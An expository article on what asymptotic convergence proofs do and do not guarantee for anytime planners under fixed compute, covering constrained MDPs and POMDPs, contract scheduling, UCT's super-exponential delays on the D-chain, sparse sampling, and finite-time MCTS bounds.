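# Asymptotic safety proofs and anytime planners with fixed compute

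## What does a proof "in the limit" promise to a planner that must stop?

A planner is an algorithm that uses a model of the world to choose an action, or a sequence of actions, before acting. Robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs all rely on planners. Most planning problems of practical size are too large to solve exactly, so planners approximate by simulating possible futures or sampling possible paths, improving their answer as they go. Many of these methods have an asymptotic guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that the answer approaches the best one, or comes to respect a safety limit, as computation goes to infinity. Real planners have a finite budget of simulations, samples, iterations or seconds, and the machine must act on whatever answer it has when the budget runs out. An asymptotic guarantee does not cover that answer, however large the budget.

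### A robot near a staircase

For example, a robot might deliver parcels in an office building. The short route takes two minutes and passes an open staircase, where the robot falls on 2% of trips. The long route takes five minutes and avoids the stairs. Each delivery earns 10 points, and each minute of travel subtracts one. A fall breaks the robot, and no action leads out of that state.

This is a small Markov decision process (MDP): a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its value is the total reward it earns on average, and Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, write that value step by step. In simplified notation, the value of a state s under a policy that picks action a there is

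V(s) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

the immediate reward plus the value of each possible next state, weighted by its probability. For the robot, the short route is worth 0.98 × 10 − 2 = 7.8 points and the long one 10 − 5 = 5. The best policy therefore takes the short route and wrecks the robot about once in fifty trips, because nothing in the reward stands for the price of a robot.

A constraint fixes this. It is a limit on cost, risk or permitted states that a policy must respect while earning reward, such as "the chance of a fall on any trip is at most 0.1%". This rules out always taking the short route. But a policy that takes the short route at random on one trip in twenty still meets the constraint on average, with a risk of exactly 0.1%, and earns slightly more than the long route alone. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2025), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent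 Online Belief Space Planning*, make a related objection to averaged constraints, which is that an acceptable average can hide unacceptable individual values.

So far we have assumed that the robot can observe its exact position. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) it can't, so it plans from a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Suppose the belief puts 10% on being at the edge of the stairs and 90% on being mid-corridor, and the robot has a sensor that beeps 80% of the time at the edge and 5% of the time elsewhere. If the sensor beeps, Bayes' rule raises the probability of being at the edge from 10% to 64%. A policy for a POMDP assigns an action to each belief, or equivalently to each history of actions and observations. The number of possible histories grows quickly. With four actions and ten observations, there are about 10¹⁶ after ten steps.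 *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) notes that exact solution is intractable and that approximate planners have taken over, and this growth is one reason why.

### Planners that can stop early

The idea of designing for interruption goes back to *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988). Their example was a robot that must classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The objects appear from behind a partition at irregular intervals. Longer analysis makes a correct classification more likely, but the time available varies. Dean and Boddy coined the name "anytime algorithms" for procedures suited to this kind of task. A scheduler can suspend and resume them with almost no overhead, they return an answer whenever they stop, and their answers improve with time in a well-behaved way.

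They described that improvement with a curve of answer quality against computation time, now called a performance profile. Some profiles stay flat and then jump, some rise in a straight line, and some rise steeply and then level off. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, surveyed the harder case of systems that combine several anytime algorithms, where a controller must decide how much time each one gets.

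Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) has the largest theoretical literature of any anytime planner. It grows a tree of possible futures by repeated simulation and averages the results at each node. Its standard form, UCT, adds a bonus to each branch's average, larger for branches it has tried less, and follows the branch with the highest total.

A contract algorithm, by contrast, receives its running time in advance and sets its internal parameters to fit. If interrupted early, it may return a meaningless result (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*). Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein proposed the standard way to make it interruptible in 1991. Their method runs the algorithm for 1 unit of time, then afresh for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and when interrupted returns the result of the longest finished run. The worst moment to interrupt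 is just before a run ends. Just before the 8-unit run finishes, for example, almost 15 units have passed and the longest finished run had 4. The ratio of elapsed time to the longest finished run approaches four as the runs lengthen, and Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, cite a proof that no schedule on a single processor does better. With two processors, they reduce the ratio to about 2.6.

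A good forecast of when the interruption will come also helps. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that a correct prediction cuts the factor to 2 while keeping the worst case at 4, but they also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the prediction can eliminate the whole gain.

None of this guarantees anything about the answer itself. Bernstein and colleagues assume that profiles never fall, and concede that in general nobody knows an algorithm's profile on a given problem. A planner could return the staircase route at every interruption in the first hour and still be an anytime planner in Dean and Boddy's sense.

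### Four kinds of guarantee

Let Xₙ be the error in a planner's answer after n steps, such as the value lost relative to the best plan or the amount by which the plan's risk exceeds the allowed level. Xₙ is random because the simulations are random. In the table, δ is a tolerated probability of failure.

| Guarantee | Exact form | What it fixes at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence in probability | for every ε > 0, P(Xₙ > ε) → 0 as n → ∞ | nothing |
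| Almost sure convergence | P(Xₙ → 0) = 1 | nothing |
| Finite-time bound | for each n, P(Xₙ > f(n, δ)) ≤ δ | a limit on the error, if the user chose n beforehand |
| Anytime guarantee | P(Xₙ ≤ g(n, δ) for all n) ≥ 1 − δ | a limit on the error, whatever the reason for stopping there |

Almost sure convergence and convergence in probability differ in what happens along a single run. UC Santa Cruz's *Modes of convergence for sequences of random variables* (2017) restates almost sure convergence as the condition that the largest error from step n onwards, not just the error at step n, goes to zero in probability. MIT's *Convergence of Random Variables* (2018) gives the classic example of a sequence that converges in probability but not almost surely. The error at step n is 1 with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise, independently at each step. The chance of an error is 0.1% at step 1,000 and keeps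 shrinking towards zero, so the sequence converges in probability. But the chance of getting from step 1,001 to step 1,000,000 without an error is also only 0.1%, and errors keep recurring for ever.

Even almost sure convergence does not guarantee that the average loss goes to zero. In another of the MIT examples, the nth error is n with probability 1/n and zero otherwise, and one random draw decides the whole sequence. The error settles at zero in almost every run, but the expected error is 1 at every n. The same would happen to a planner if the loss from each failure grew as fast as failures became rarer.

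A finite-time bound gives a numerical limit on the error after a fixed amount of computation. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest such bound, the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 lies within √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) of the true mean, except with probability at most δ. For 1,000 simulated trips and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.043. That guarantee holds after finitely many trips, but the margin is far too wide to certify a fall risk of 0.1%. Bounds for tree search can also contain constants unknown to the user. The one Kong and Indelman prove depends partly on the value gap between the best action and the runner-up, which is part of what the search is meant to determine.

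Hoeffding's inequality holds for one n, chosen in advance. A planner that stops as soon as its estimated risk falls below the limit has chosen n by looking at the data, so the 5% error probability no longer applies. If it can keep checking intervals at this fixed confidence level indefinitely, one of them will eventually exclude the true risk. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, explain the difference between fixed-n and anytime guarantees by where "for all n" appears. A fixed-n bound places it outside the probability statement, while an anytime guarantee places it inside, so that one event of probability 1 − δ covers every possible stopping time.

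One way to move it inside is to divide the failure probability among all values of n, so that the shares add up to no more than δ, and apply Hoeffding's inequality with each share. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) builds its risk bounds this way. If step n gets the share δ/(n(n + 1)), the margin at n = 1,000 grows from 0.043 to 0.094. Other constructions are tighter. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) reports intervals less than twice as wide as the usual large-sample ones across five orders of magnitude in n. Accepting that extra width seems reasonable for a planner that would otherwise stop on a lucky streak.

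Mathis and Waudby-Smith lose less statistical efficiency by requiring validity only up to a maximum n, which suits any system with a hard budget. But their guarantee becomes exact only as the starting sample size goes to infinity. "Anytime-valid" guarantees can therefore be asymptotic, so readers can't tell from the name alone whether a method's guarantee is exact.

The four guarantees are only partly ordered by strength. An anytime guarantee is the strongest, since it implies a finite-time bound at every n. If its margin shrinks to zero for every δ, it also implies almost sure convergence. Almost sure convergence implies convergence in probability, and so does a finite-time bound with a shrinking margin. Neither a finite-time bound nor almost sure convergence implies the other. The error with probability 1/n has a finite-time bound but does not converge almost surely, while an almost surely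 convergent method may have no known rate.

A guarantee with a fixed error margin does not imply that a learner converges to the best policy. Dann and colleagues show this for the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bounds common in reinforcement learning, which limit how often a learner falls short of the best policy by more than a chosen ε. A learner can satisfy such a bound and still fall short by ε/2 in every episode forever. Many PAC methods deliberately stop learning once they are within ε. On a fixed budget, a small known error may well be better than an unknown one that eventually vanishes. Bounds on regret, the total reward lost relative to the best policy, have a different weakness, which is that a few severe failures can count the same as many small ones. Dann and colleagues point out that a medical system with an optimal regret bound could still give infinitely many patients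 the worst possible treatment.

### The same limit, a different n

Suppose the delivery robot can use either of two planners. After n simulations, planner A returns a plan with a 1/n chance of a fall, and planner B returns one with a 1/ln n chance. These rates are invented, but both go to zero, so a theorem about the limit alone applies equally to both. At n = 1,000, planner A's plan has a fall risk of 0.1%, which just meets the constraint. Planner B's plan has a risk of 14.5%, which is higher than the risk of walking past the stairs with no planning at all. Planner B would need e¹⁰⁰⁰ simulations, a number with 435 digits, to reach 0.1%.

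Statisticians have long known that limit theorems, as Lucien Le Cam put it in 1986, "are logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n". Geyer (2012) quotes this remark in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT* and illustrates it with an estimator that equals 42 until the sample size reaches ten billion, then switches to a respectable estimate. In the limit, this estimator is as good as the respectable one.

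Nobody would build that estimator, and Geyer still considers limit theorems useful as a heuristic. They suggest methods that often work at ordinary sample sizes, and he advises simulating at the size one actually has to check. In one of his genetics examples, the large-sample theory needed correcting with 500 individuals but was fine with 2,000. Planners can be tested the same way, but the result holds only for the compute budget and building tested, and only as far as the simulator is accurate. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk of a fall is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent test runs without a fall.

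### Quality and safety can converge separately

A planner's guarantees that its plan is good and that the plan respects the constraint may each hold from the start or only in the limit. For example, a delivery robot could start with a long route already known to be safe and replace it only with plans it has verified. Its safety would not depend on the compute budget, although its deliveries might be slow for a while. The usual constrained tree search, which tunes a penalty on risk as it runs, satisfies the constraint only at convergence, a limit that Zhitnikov and Indelman complain "is never reached".

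Their own planner removes dangerous actions from the search tree as it finds them, so whenever it is interrupted, the tree contains only actions that pass the safety test. They also prove that the value estimates of one version of the method converge in probability, but this guarantee of quality is only asymptotic. The safety guarantee covers only the tree as expanded so far, so an action can pass the test even if it leads to danger in a future the search has not yet sampled.

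Barenboim and Indelman's *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2023), by contrast, bounds how far the current plan's value is from the best plan's value at any moment, for problems with discrete states and observations. In the staircase example, the plan with the best value broke the robot, so a tight bound on value does not protect the robot unless the reward or a constraint accounts for the fall.

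A limit theorem is also useful under a finite budget because it can expose design flaws that no amount of computation would fix. Zhitnikov and Indelman found such a flaw in the averaging step of tree search. When the search finds that an action is dangerous and deletes it, the rewards from earlier simulations of that action remain in the averages higher up the tree, where they distort the value of plans the robot might follow. Their analysis of the limit shows that dangerous samples can accumulate indefinitely and spoil the result, so whenever their planner deletes an action, it also subtracts that action's past contributions from the averages.

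## How long can standard tree search take to find the best action?

UCT, the standard form of Monte Carlo tree search, has an asymptotic guarantee that its probability of choosing a wrong action goes to zero as the number of simulations grows. On some quite small problems, though, finding the best action takes more simulations than any computer could ever run, because of the way UCT averages its results.

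### One simulation at a time

The search keeps a tree in which nodes are situations and branches are actions. For each branch it stores the number of simulations that have followed it and the average total reward they earned. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *The Second Type of Uncertainty in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, divide a simulation into four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the present situation, the search follows the branch with the highest score at each node until it reaches an action it has never tried.
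2. Expansion: it adds the resulting situation to the tree as a new node.
3. Evaluation: it estimates the value of that node, either by playing on with simple (often random) actions or with a trained neural network.
4. Backup: it works the total reward into the average of every branch on the path.

When the budget runs out, the search returns the action at the root with the most visits or the highest average. UCT's score for an action a is

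average(a) + c · √(ln N / n(a)),

where N counts the visits to the node, n(a) counts those that took action a, and c sets the weight of exploration. Suppose a node has had 100 visits. One action has an average of 0.70 from 80 visits, another has 0.60 from 20, and c is √2. The scores are 1.04 and 1.28, so the next simulation follows the action with the lower average. If it earns 0.81, that action's average rises to 0.61.

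The formula comes from the bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown but fixed payout rates. By Hoeffding's inequality, the score is an upper bound on a machine's true rate with high probability. In a tree, the payout rates change because the search keeps changing its choices further down.

### What the 2006 theorem promises

Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced UCT in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006). They wanted a small chance of error if the search stopped early, and convergence to the best action given enough time. Their main theorem covers problems with a fixed number of steps D, a fixed number of actions per state and rewards between 0 and 1, and it multiplies the exploration bonus by D. After n simulations, the bias of the value estimate at the root shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, and the probability of picking a wrong action there goes to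 zero "at a polynomial rate", which gives convergence only in probability. Other researchers later had to repair part of the proof.

A polynomial rate can be very slow if the exponent is tiny. The bound behind the theorem has the form C · n^(−k) after n simulations, with k = (ρ/2) · (Δ/36)². Here Δ is the gap in value between the best action and the runner-up, and C and ρ are positive constants that the theorem leaves unspecified. If Δ is 0.1 and ρ is 1, halving the bound takes 2²⁵⁹²⁰⁰ times as many simulations. This is only an upper limit on the error, and UCT may do far better. Showing how badly it can actually do requires a lower bound, from a problem on which the search is provably slow.

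### A chain of tempting exits

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) introduced such a problem, now called the D-chain. At each of its D steps, the only choices are to go on or to leave. Leaving at the first step earns 1 − 1/D, and each later exit earns 1/D less, down to zero at the last. With D = 25, the exits earn 0.96, 0.92, 0.88 and so on. Going on at all D steps earns 1.

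The best plan is to go on every time. But until some simulation reaches the end, going on at the first step never earns more than 0.92, so the average for going on stays at least 0.04 below the average for leaving. The same gap of 1/D occurs at every node along the chain. Only the exploration bonus can make the search go on, and it must do so at all 25 nodes in a single simulation.

Take a node with N visits, n of which went on. For UCT with c = √2, the bonus for going on must be at least 1/D, so

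√(2 ln N / n) ≥ 1/D, which gives N ≥ e^(n / 2D²).

In the 25-step chain, once the next node has had 100,000 visits, the current node must be visited at least e⁸⁰ times, or about 5 × 10³⁴, before the search visits the next node again. The number of visits required at the node before it is exponential in that number, and so on back to the start.

Even short chains need too many visits to solve in practice. A ten-step chain has only eleven possible endings, but the condition requires a huge number of visits when we also count the bonus that the exit receives. Working back from the deepest node, the fewest possible visits are 1, 3, 7, 16, 39, 101, 306, 1,358, about 36,600 and then about 4 × 10⁷⁹. Painter, Baioumy and colleagues (2024) ran UCT on this chain in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration*, and it kept recommending the first exit.

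Coquelin and Munos call UCT too "optimistic" about what it has seen so far. The true value of continuing down the chain is 1, but UCT's score for continuing stays below 1 for almost the whole search. The score fails as an upper bound because the rewards at a node depend on the search's own choices lower down and are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. The 2006 theorem still holds, and UCT's regret eventually grows only with the logarithm of n, after what Coquelin and Munos call a "transitory" phase. On the D-chain, that phase outlasts any practical budget.

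### Counting the visits at depth 25

More exploration helps, but not enough. Coquelin and Munos also analysed a "polynomial" variant of UCT, which replaces the logarithm with a square root, so that the bonus is √(√N / n). The condition for going on becomes

√(√N / n) ≥ √(√N / (N − n)) + 1/D,

where the first term on the right is the exit's own bonus. Dropping that term leaves N ≥ n²/D⁴. Going back one node therefore squares the number of visits and divides it by D⁴, which is 390,625 for D = 25. Below 390,625 visits this simplified condition is useless, because squaring and dividing gives a smaller number than before. The full condition is needed to get the growth started.

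Just before the prize turns up, the deepest node has had one earlier visit, which left. The node before it has sent one simulation on. With two visits in total, the two bonuses would be equal and the exit's higher average would win. With three, the bonuses are 1.32 and 0.93, which is more than enough to close a gap of 0.04. So the minimum is three. Repeating this calculation gives 7, 15, 33, 72 and 160, and then:

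| Steps from the start | 18 | 15 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest visits | 160 | 2,118 | 1.2 million | 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10⁶⁰ | 3 × 10²²⁵ | 10⁸⁸⁵ |

For the first few nodes, the count roughly doubles each time. Once it passes 390,625, the squaring dominates its growth, and the count rises from about a million to 10⁸⁸⁵ over the last ten nodes. Breadth-first search, which tries every sequence of actions in order of length, needs about 2²⁵ (34 million) steps in a full binary tree of this depth.

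Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, extend the argument to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. Its search scores an action by

average + c_puct · P · √N / (n + 1),

where P is the probability that a neural network assigns to the action and c_puct is a constant such as 2 or 4. Orseau and Munos give both actions P = 1/2 and write c for the product c_puct · P. The condition for going on then implies N ≥ (n/cD)². With c = 2 and D = 25 the divisor is only 2,500, so the squaring starts much earlier than in polynomial UCT and the result is worse. A network that had learned to favour going on would shorten the search, and one that favoured leaving would lengthen it.

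### Which figures follow from which formula

Orseau and Munos derive a general lower bound for each rule and give a numerical example, but the examples do not follow from the bounds. For polynomial UCT, the bound is 2 to the power 2^k, where k is D − 2 − 4 log₂ D rounded down. At D = 25, k is 4, so the bound is 2¹⁶, or 65,536. This is less than breadth-first search needs and far below the 2¹⁰²⁴ in their example, which the formula first reaches at D = 32.

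| Rule | Example depth | Printed bound | What the formula gives there | What it gives at depth 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial UCT | 25 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁶ | 2¹⁶ |
| AlphaZero rule, c = 2 | 20 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ |
| UCT | 16 | e^(e²⁵) | e³² | eight nested exponentials |

The printed bounds are still true. The general formulas are loose because they omit terms for simplicity, and working through the full conditions node by node gives more than the printed number in all three examples. For polynomial UCT at depth 25, the closed formula proves a bound of 2¹⁶, while the underlying inequality proves 10⁸⁸⁵, which is well above the printed 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸).

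The 2007 paper by Coquelin and Munos has a more serious error. It gives a bound of 10¹⁵⁶⁸³⁷ for polynomial UCT at depth 20, based on an induction that adds the exponents 1 + 2 + 3 where repeated squaring gives 1 + 2 + 4. With the correct exponents, the induction yields a number below one because it starts squaring from two visits. Orseau and Munos report an oversight in the original proofs for rewards between 0 and 1 and fix it by letting the count double until it is large enough to square. The bound is still a double exponential in the depth for polynomial UCT and a tower of exponentials for UCT.

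### How far the result reaches

The D-chain is a worst case because its rewards are misleading at every step, always by just enough to make leaving the chain look better than anything seen further along it.

A planner stopped after any feasible number of simulations leaves at once and earns 0.96, so it loses 4% of the best reward. But the loss rises to 0.52 if we halve the value of every exit, to 0.48, 0.46 and so on, and keep the prize at 1. Halving the values also shrinks the gap at each node to 0.02, which makes exploration easier, yet UCT still needs far more than 10²⁰⁰ simulations at depth 25. A planner's user can therefore infer little about the size of the loss from the length of the delay, and would need to know both.

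Orseau and Munos point out that the original chain problem is deterministic, so an algorithm could avoid visiting a finished ending twice, and their bounds would not apply to it. Such an algorithm would need at most 26 simulations at depth 25, one for each ending. To rule this out, they replace the endings with an infinite tree, in which no branch is ever finished. Real problems lie between these two cases. Many games have short forced endings that a program can mark as settled, and Moerland and colleagues describe an existing method, MCTS-Solver, that passes proven wins and losses up the tree.

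Moerland and colleagues' own version of tree search tracks how much of the tree below each action remains unexplored and directs the search there. They tested it on a different chain, where only the far end earns 1 and every exit before it earns nothing. Ordinary tree search learned nothing on chains of length 25, 50 and 100, even with their larger budgets, while the modified version learned on all of them. Ordinary search receives no signal until a simulation reaches the end, so it spreads its simulations evenly and needs about 2^N of them for a chain of length N. This failure is much milder than the D-chain's, but it can occur without rewards designed to mislead the search. Moerland and colleagues still call these chains unrepresentative of most reinforcement learning problems. On four standard tasks, including the Atari game Pong, their version did as well as ordinary search or better,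 with the clearest gains at small budgets.

A single misleading reward can also greatly slow the search. In *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024) consider a binary tree with a reward of 1 deep on one side and a misleading reward right below the root on the other. If breadth-first search takes T steps to find the reward of 1, an AlphaZero-style search takes on the order of T² times the square of the misleading reward. With a misleading reward of 0.5 and the reward of 1 at depth 25, their bound comes to 2⁴⁶ simulations, about 70 trillion, against at most 2²⁶ steps for breadth-first search. This example seems more realistic than the D-chain, since planning problems often have an early reward that leads nowhere.

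### What it costs to avoid the trap

Orseau and colleagues' own algorithm solves the D-chain in at most (D + 1) · 2^D node visits, or about 870 million at depth 25. It builds on Levin tree search, which visits nodes in order of depth divided by the probability that a given policy assigns to the path. Levin tree search is guaranteed to expand at most (d + 1)/π nodes before finding a solution at depth d to which the policy gives probability π, as restated in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2026). Both methods assume a deterministic world. Orseau and colleagues caution that their examples do not show that their algorithm is a better choice than MCTS in general, particularly for adversarial or random environments.

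Coquelin and Munos corrected UCT by multiplying the bonus by a factor that grows exponentially with the remaining depth. This makes the score an upper bound on a node's value, with high probability at all times, and the resulting regret bound is an anytime guarantee. However, the larger bonus also causes a long period of almost uniform exploration, even in a tree where one side holds only zeros and the other only ones. At depth 25, the bound on the average loss per simulation stays at or above 1, the largest possible loss, until about 10²² simulations.

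Randomised search can also escape the trap. Painter and colleagues tested MENTS, which adds a bonus for keeping choices random, and it quickly found the prize in the ten-step chain. They then cut the prize to 0.5, which made leaving at once for 0.9 the best plan. With the weight on randomness set to 1, MENTS converges to the wrong action because the long path offers so many random choices that it values continuing at 2.74. A lower weight fixes this but often leaves too little exploration for the original chain. Painter and colleagues propose two other algorithms that converge to the best action at any setting. Their expected loss after n simulations is at most C · e^(−kn), where the constants C and k depend on the problem.

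### Why UCT often works anyway

In their original experiments, Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random game trees in which each move has a hidden value and the sum along the path decides the winner. With B moves per position and D moves per game, UCT needed on the order of B^(D/2) simulations to find the right move. This matches alpha-beta search, the classic method for chess programs, and is roughly the square root of the number of possible games. In these trees a good move improves every outcome below it, so averaging even a few poorly played games helps identify the better move. In the D-chain, by contrast, the best ending is right next to the worst exit.

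They also tested UCT on a sailing problem, where a boat must cross a grid in changing wind. On grids of up to 40 × 40, UCT needed far fewer samples than two rival methods to reach the same error. Neither experiment tests the theorem directly, because the game-tree version used a different bonus that changed with depth, and the sailing problem fell outside the theorem's assumptions. The sailing planners also started with state values within 10% of the correct ones, which a planner in a new environment would not have.

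Later work supports the view that UCT's success depends on the structure of the problem. Painter and colleagues attribute UCT's good results on a similar sailing problem to its dense reward, which gives the search feedback on every move. On a frozen lake with holes and a single rewarded goal, UCT improved more slowly than their methods. James, Konidaris and Rosman (2017), in *An Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, present experiments suggesting that even purely random playouts are good enough when values vary smoothly across the tree, and they consider this the reason for the success of MCTS. However, smoothness is a property of the problem, and the convergence theorem does not require it. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, noted that UCT had done very well in Go but that attempts to repeat this success in chess had failed.

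UCT's objective may also be wrong for a planner. Its formula is designed to keep the total regret of the simulations low, but a robot isn't damaged when it falls down the stairs in a simulation. Only the action finally taken has real consequences, so a planner can explore bad-looking actions more than UCT does. In *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman acknowledge that UCT accounts for most of Monte Carlo planning's successes, but argue that it is unlikely to be the best choice for making decisions one at a time.

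UCT is still in use. In *Agent-UCT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapt it to search for good sequences of language-model calls, taking into account the cost of each evaluation. They prove that total regret grows at most logarithmically with the number of evaluations, and they checked the chain of proof with the proof assistant Lean. They warn, citing Coquelin and Munos, that the constants in the bound, which depend on the depth of the tree and the gaps between values, "can grow severely with depth". In their tests, the method scored 69.6% on a question-answering task, against 68.0% for plain UCT.

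## What can be proved about tree search after a finite number of simulations?

The 2006 theorem on UCT leaves its constants unspecified, so nobody can use it to calculate how many simulations are enough. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) proves that an earlier planner, sparse sampling, comes within any chosen error of the best policy, and gives a formula for the computation it needs.

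### A budget fixed in advance

Sparse sampling needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. From the present state, it calls the simulator C times for each of the k available actions. It repeats this from every state it reaches, down to depth H, where it values all states at zero. Working back up, it averages the values of the C sampled next states for each action, multiplies by a discount factor γ (the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps with each step of delay), and adds the immediate reward. It values a state at the total for its best action, whereas UCT averages over good and bad actions alike.

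For rewards of at most 1 in size, let V = 1/(1 − γ) be the largest possible value, ε the permitted error and λ = ε(1 − γ)²/4. The running time is then on the order of (kC)^H, with

H = log_γ(λ/V), rounded up, and C = (V/λ)² · (2H · ln(kH(V/λ)²) + ln(1/λ)).

The bound does not depend on the number of states. A few samples may give a poor picture of which states can come next, but the planner needs only the average value of those states. The precision of that average depends on the number of samples and the range of the values, however many outcomes are possible. Discounting keeps the errors from growing without limit as the tree gets deeper. If the estimates one level down are wrong by at most e, and sampling adds at most λ, the estimates at this level are wrong by at most γ(λ + e), where γ is the discount factor.

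With γ = 0.9, two actions and ε = 0.1 (1% of the largest possible value), λ is 0.00025, H is 101 and C is about 8.6 × 10¹², so the budget is about 10¹³³⁷ simulator calls. Value iteration, the classical method, needs about a hundred sweeps, each of which recomputes the value of every state. Sparse sampling's bound is smaller than value iteration's only if the problem has more than about 10⁶⁶⁰ states. Even with γ = 0.5, where a reward ten steps away counts about a thousandth as much as an immediate one, the budget is about 10⁷⁰ calls.

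Kearns and colleagues suggest sampling less at deeper levels, where errors matter less, and report that this reduces the running time to its square root, ignoring logarithmic factors. Those factors are large here, and the example would still need about 10⁸⁷⁵ calls.

The upper bound of 10¹³³⁷ calls may be far above the true worst case. Kearns and colleagues also prove a lower bound, using a binary tree with a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. Any planner that has only a simulator must search for that leaf, which takes on the order of 2^h calls, where h = log_γ ε. For the same γ and ε, h is about 22, so the lower bound is about four million calls.

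Sparse sampling is also a contract algorithm, since it needs ε before it starts. Kearns and colleagues propose rerunning it with smaller and smaller ε for as long as time allows.

### Repairing the 2006 proof

UCT's bonus, √(ln t / s) for an action tried s times in t visits, suits averages whose probability of being far from the mean falls exponentially with the distance. Averages of independent rewards have this property by Hoeffding's inequality. Rewards in a tree are not independent, but the 2006 proof required their averages to have the same property. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that the argument for this applies a lemma about conditionally independent quantities to quantities that are not conditionally independent.

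They also doubt that anyone can prove the claim as stated. Audibert and colleagues had shown in 2009 that the regret of this kind of rule falls only polynomially, even on slot machines with fixed payout rates. Salomon and Audibert later proved that no rule can do better without knowing the total number of plays in advance.

Shah and colleagues therefore assume only that an average of s rewards exceeds its limit by z/√s or more with probability at most β/z^ξ, for some constants β and ξ, and that the same bound holds for falling short by that much. To keep the probability of such an error to at most t^(−α) after t visits, they set z to β^(1/ξ) · t^(α/ξ) and use z/√s as the bonus. With the best choice of parameters, α/ξ is 1/4, so the bonus is proportional to t^(1/4)/√s. At 10,000 visits, t^(1/4) is 10, while √(ln t) is about 3, so the corrected search explores more.

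The main step of the proof shows that the property passes up the tree. If the average for every action at a node has it, so does the average at the node itself, with different constants. Starting from the leaves and working up to the root, Shah and colleagues prove that after n simulations

|E[estimate] − best value| ≤ γ^H · ε₀ + O(1/√n),

where H is the depth of the tree and ε₀ is the largest error in the values assigned to its leaves. The first term does not depend on n. With γ = 0.9 and a depth of 25, 7% of the leaf error can remain after any number of simulations.

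The second term shrinks at the same rate as the error in an ordinary sample average, but the O notation omits the constant factor. For a single node with two actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and a gap of 0.1 between the actions, the formula gives a bias of at least 800/√n after n visits, which falls to 0.1 only after 64 million visits. With a gap of 0.01, that takes 640 billion visits. The constant can be far larger in a deep tree, since a bonus of this form needs at least 10⁸⁸⁵ simulations on the 25-step D-chain.

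This version of the theorem covers only deterministic transitions. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, 2025) extends the approach to random transitions and continuous actions, with an error that shrinks like n^(−ζ) for some ζ below 1/2. Its method also replaces the plain average with a power mean, which a user can set anywhere between the average and the maximum.

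*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) extends finite-simulation error bounds to planners that account for risk as well as average cost. The objective is (1/b) · ln E[e^(bX)] for a random cost X, where a larger b gives more weight to bad outcomes. Suppose a fall down the stairs costs 10 and has a probability of 2%. The average cost is 0.2, but with b = 1 the risk-averse cost is 6.1. The leading factor in the error bound is e^(2bR) for costs between −R and R, which is about 500 million in this example. Offsetting that factor requires multiplying the number of simulations by its square. The bound may be loose, but it makes sense that greater risk aversion requires more simulations, because a rare disaster dominates the objective and few simulations include one.

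### Constants a user would have to know

Kong and Indelman carry the corrected analysis over to POMDPs. With the parameters they use in their experiment, their theorem for discrete observations keeps the estimate at the root within

√(2β / (δn))

of the best achievable value after n simulations, except with probability δ. For continuous observations, they sort sensor readings into cells, treat each reading as if it were the centre of its cell, and add a second error term for what this loses. The bound holds at a finite n, but someone who wants a number from it has to supply the constants.

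| What the bound depends on | Could a user know it? |
|---|---|
| Largest possible value, number of actions, planning depth | Yes, from the statement of the problem |
| Smallest non-zero probability of any observation | Yes, if the sensor model is explicit |
| Gap between the best action and the runner-up | Only by solving the problem, or from a proof about its structure |
| Continuous case: how densely readings fall, and how far a small change in a reading can shift the belief | With some analysis of the sensor model |
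| Continuous case: how far a small shift in the belief can change the best achievable value | At best a crude limit, since it concerns the unknown solution |

The robot's beeper from the staircase example is not a problem. It beeps at least 5% of the time and is silent at least 20% of the time, so the smallest observation probability is 5%.

The main obstacle is the gap. It enters β through a factor of (2/gap)², which the proof raises to high powers. A search could estimate the gap as it runs, but the theorem does not cover using an estimate in place of the true value. The bound also becomes enormous when two actions are almost equally good, even though choosing the worse one would then make almost no difference.

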